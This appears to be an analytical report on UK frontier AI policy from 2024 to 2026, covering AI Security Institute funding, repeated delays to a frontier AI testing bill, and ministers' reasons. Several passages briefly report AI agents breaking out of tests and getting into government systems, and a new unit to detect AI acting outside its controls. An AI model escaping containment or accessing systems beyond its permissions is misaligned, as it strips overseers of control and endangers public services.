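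On 24 October 2026, four days before his first Budget, John Healey's Treasury announced an additional £120m for the institute. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the whole AI package at more than £700m. The package also included £40m for a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that act outside their intended controls.

The Treasury justified the security spending much as Kyle had justified the new name. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argued that the country would get the economic benefits of AI only if businesses and public services could withstand the threats, and that managing the risks would give investors confidence. Evidently, a finance ministry that wants growth can fund AI safety work for sound economic reasons.

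This kind of safety policy is also easy for a finance ministry to support. The institute's tests cost public money but impose no legal duty on any company, so they add nothing to the administrative costs that the growth drive set out to cut. The decision is weak evidence about Reeves, however, because Healey made it after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly broken out of tests, when the risks were much harder for any Chancellor to ignore. More money will let the institute do more testing and research, but it does not oblige anyone to hand over a model.

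## Why is there still no frontier AI law, and did the growth drive cause the delay?

The frontier AI bill would have made companies hand over their models for testing, which they now do voluntarily. Ministers postponed it twice and then stopped giving a date. The wish for growth was part of the reason, but there is better evidence that they feared upsetting the United States and losing access to American AI. No published account of the delay shows Reeves or the Treasury blocking the bill.

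### The promise

Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Labour did not name the companies, but they would almost certainly have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the AI Security Institute tests before release. The law would have excluded nearly every other business that builds or uses AI.

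The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, was more cautious. In it, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on these developers, but it did not list an AI bill among those planned for that session.

On 26 July, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was still presenting AI legislation as a way to get the economic gains from AI. He said that the government remained committed to it "so that we can realise the enormous benefits" of the technology, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025).

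### How the bill slipped

Ministers originally planned a short bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources briefed on the plans, that the bill would have required companies to give their large models to the institute for testing. Ministers had hoped to publish it before Christmas 2024, but by February the sources did not expect it before the summer.

In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle wanted a "comprehensive" bill instead, covering copyright as well as safety. The bill would not be ready for the next King's Speech, which people in government expected in about May 2026, so the change delayed legislation by at least another year.

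Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, and the government's language became vaguer. When an MP asked in December what the government was doing to regulate AI, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that "AI is already regulated in the UK", according to Parallel Parliament. He said the government would act where existing laws were not enough. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, the government said it "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions".

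The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, included the Regulating for Growth Bill but, as Jones noted, did not mention an AI bill. Three weeks later, in a House of Lords debate, peers pressed for an AI bill covering all sectors. One proposed that a cross-party committee of both Houses take evidence on it first, according to Westminster Brief.

### Did Reeves stop it?

The timing is consistent with the growth drive causing the delay, since ministers missed their Christmas target for the bill just as Starmer, Reeves and Reynolds were asking regulators for ideas to help growth. The Guardian's sources said ministers were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Jirotka and Grieman (2025), two researchers writing in the New Statesman, wrote that the government's hesitancy "seems borne out of the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". They were interpreting from outside government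 and did not report anything a minister had said or done.

However, ministers could want AI investment without any pressure from the Treasury. DSIT was itself promoting AI, and its job included attracting AI companies. Requiring a handful of companies to submit their models would also have added almost nothing to the administrative costs that the growth drive set out to cut. If Reeves did object to the bill, it was more likely because of the signal it would send to investors. She may have objected in private, since ministers' discussions about which bills to introduce are confidential, but there is no evidence that she did.

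The government also kept legislating on AI during the growth drive where it saw a specific harm. Narayan gave two examples in evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ministers had made clear that developers could be criminally liable if their models were able to create child sexual abuse material, and they were seeking powers to bring more chatbots under online safety law. Neither measure dealt with the general risks of frontier AI.

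### Washington and access to models

The evidence that ministers were worried about the United States is stronger. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that a version of the bill had existed for months but was in doubt because of Donald Trump's election. Its anonymous sources were in the governing party and knew about the plans. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration that month also suggests that ministers had this concern.

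The same suspicion came up in Parliament a year later, in February 2026, when Lord Rook asked Narayan about rumours that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with the United States was weakening its ties with other countries. Narayan called the US a "very key ally" and listed the other governments he had recently met, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Neither of them mentioned the bill, so the exchange proves little about it.

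On 8 July 2026, MPs asked Narayan whether it was satisfactory that companies did not have to submit their models (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He replied that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained access to models before release by passing a law. He added that Britain was the only country outside the United States with such access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He asked why the government should switch from a method that worked to an unproven one.

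He did not rule out a law "at some point". But he called Britain's access "very tenuous" and said it had come from the institute's skill, not from statute. He said that none of the three companies was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there, which limited what the government could do.

This argument for caution is reasonable, but it became weaker two months later, when the institute did not test Mythos 5.1 even though Britain had no testing law for Anthropic to object to.

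The American explanation overlaps with the growth explanation, since most of the companies that ministers hoped to attract were American. Ministers would have had much the same companies in mind whether they dropped the bill to please Trump or to please investors.

### Copyright

In December 2024 the government proposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Writers, musicians and publishers objected strongly, and in the spring of 2025 the House of Lords held up a separate data bill over the issue. That June the Guardian quoted a government source who hoped to use the AI bill to find a solution.

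This probably made the bill much harder to pass. A short bill on testing concerned a few AI developers, but adding copyright made it matter to newspapers, record labels and novelists across the country. The addition of copyright is a good explanation for the delay after mid-2025, but it does not explain why ministers missed their first target, because the original bill was separate from the copyright proposals.

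### Changing ministers and the end of DSIT

Kyle was technology secretary for 14 months and Kendall for ten. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) records that Kendall was still answering MPs' questions about her department on 8 July 2026. Twelve days later, Starmer was no longer prime minister, and Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department.

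Responsibility for AI was then split. Narayan stayed on as AI minister but moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, while Reynolds ran the new department for business and science. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Burnham had said he would need persuading to have a Cabinet minister dedicated to AI.

Turnover may have slowed the bill, but this is an inference from these dates, and none of the reports on the delay gives it as the main cause. It cannot explain the first two delays, since Kyle was in office for both. Narayan, who had been AI minister since September 2025, also provided some continuity.

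Turnover matters more for what happened in 2026. In September the Guardian reported that Starmer's ministers had been working on plans to make testing before release compulsory. Those plans lapsed when his government fell. If the report is right, the government was still pursuing the central idea of the 2024 promise while Reeves was Chancellor, more than a year after the growth drive began, so it is unlikely that the growth drive had ended it.

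Industry opposition does not fully explain the delay either, because OpenAI has called for legislation in Britain. A company can have commercial reasons for wanting a law, such as binding its competitors or having one predictable set of rules, but ministers still cannot assume that every company they might regulate opposes one.

Burnham's ministers did not settle the question quickly. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, though he had published an article in The Times. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how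 far rules should go and even which risks they should address.

### The case for a law as a growth policy

By late 2026, supporters of a law were also making their case in terms of growth. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, argued that Britain will benefit from AI only if people and businesses adopt it widely, which they will not do unless they trust it. The MPs thought AI agents had already damaged that trust by breaking out of tests and getting into government systems.

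They found ten gaps in Britain's protections:

- The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- It has no legal power to get access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies companies' claims about safety.
- Controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of unreleased models are insufficient.
- Companies do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
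- They do not have to report serious incidents.
- The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
- Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
- People who suffer harm have inadequate ways to get redress.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The testing duty originally promised for a handful of companies would have dealt with the second gap and perhaps some of the third and fifth. The committee wanted much more, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, and criminal penalties for using models to cause harm. It also wanted an international convention, which it saw as one of five approaches that should work together, not as a substitute for British law.

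The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for an AI bill in September. Its inquiry had shown that nobody in government had a clear view of the whole system. Baroness Chakrabarti told Narayan in February that three regulators had appeared before the committee and none had the power to say a new AI product should not be used. Narayan answered that regulators mostly deal with harm after release, while the institute looks for risks beforehand. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked whether the government had finished the analysis of regulatory gaps that MPs had requested in 2023, he said he had "not seen a single look" covering AI as a whole.

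### Where the £400bn comes from

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AI could make the British economy up to £400bn larger after ten years. The figure starts from an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of UK labour productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour. The committee applied the top of this range to the current size of the economy:

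- At 1.3 points, the gain is about £38bn in the first year. Compounded over ten years, it comes to roughly £400bn.
- At 0.4 points, the same method gives about £12bn in the first year and roughly £120bn after ten.

The committee wrote "up to", but readers who remember only the headline figure will overlook that it is more than three times the low estimate. The calculation also assumes that people work as much as before. If AI puts some of them out of work for long, higher productivity will not raise output by as much.

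The bigger problem for the argument about legislation is that the £400bn is an estimate of what AI might add, not what a law might add. The committee would also need to know how much adoption depends on trust, and how much a frontier AI law would increase that trust. Its evidence on the first point is mixed. The business minister Blair McDougall told MPs in July that adoption was often "quite widespread but quite shallow", and that people were unsure how far they wanted to go with AI, according to the Business and Trade Committee. But most UK financial firms were already using AI without any such law. Distrust may do more to limit what firms use AI for than to stop them from using it.

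### Reynolds's reply

Jonathan Reynolds, who as business secretary had signed the letter that began the growth drive outside finance, responded to calls for a frontier AI law in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'* (2026)). He also rejected compulsory independent testing before release as "counter-productive" (EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026)).

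Reynolds was making a point about security as well as growth. Britain needs advanced models to defend itself against attacks that use AI, so losing them could make the country less safe (Business Quarter (2026), *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). He also doubted that a British law would do much good, saying that it was "not as easy" as passing one and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett (2026), *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He has a point here, because Britain cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing an open-weight model. The committee also accepted that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction.

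His main claim, that companies would withhold their models, is harder to assess. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American tools if there were a new regulator. Reynolds described a different loss, since a company could stop sharing unreleased models with the institute and still sell the finished product to British customers. Withdrawing the product would cost the company money, and no company is on record as threatening to do so over a British testing law.

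Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union's experience gives this some support, since its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models and American companies still sell there. But the EU is a much larger market, and companies might not accept the same terms from Britain. If Narayan was right that no country outside the United States has obtained early access by law, compulsory testing also has no close precedent.

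Reynolds's position differed from that of Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. A day before his interview, she had called for independent evaluation to become an established requirement before advanced models go on sale, and compared it with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. According to Business Quarter, she contrasted the world's annual AI spending of more than £2tn with the institute's annual funding of £80m. She did not say that Britain should impose the requirement alone.

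### Burnham's preference for international principles

Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill. On 30 November he told senior MPs that countries must urgently agree that humans should always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He spoke after a cyberattack, probably AI-assisted, on the department that pays benefits and pensions. Khan lists Burnham's four principles as human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. Khan also notes that Burnham did not commit to new laws.

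He hopes to turn the principles into an agreement, the Manchester Compact, while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Britain would then not be acting alone, but the agreement would need the support of the United States and China, where companies develop most frontier AI. The White House reportedly blocked British testing that autumn, so American support is far from certain.

According to Business Quarter, Burnham has kept the option of introducing protections in Britain before the talks finish. If he used it to require independent verification, the obvious measure would be compulsory testing. Starmer's ministers were reportedly preparing this, and Reynolds rejected it a week after Burnham's speech.
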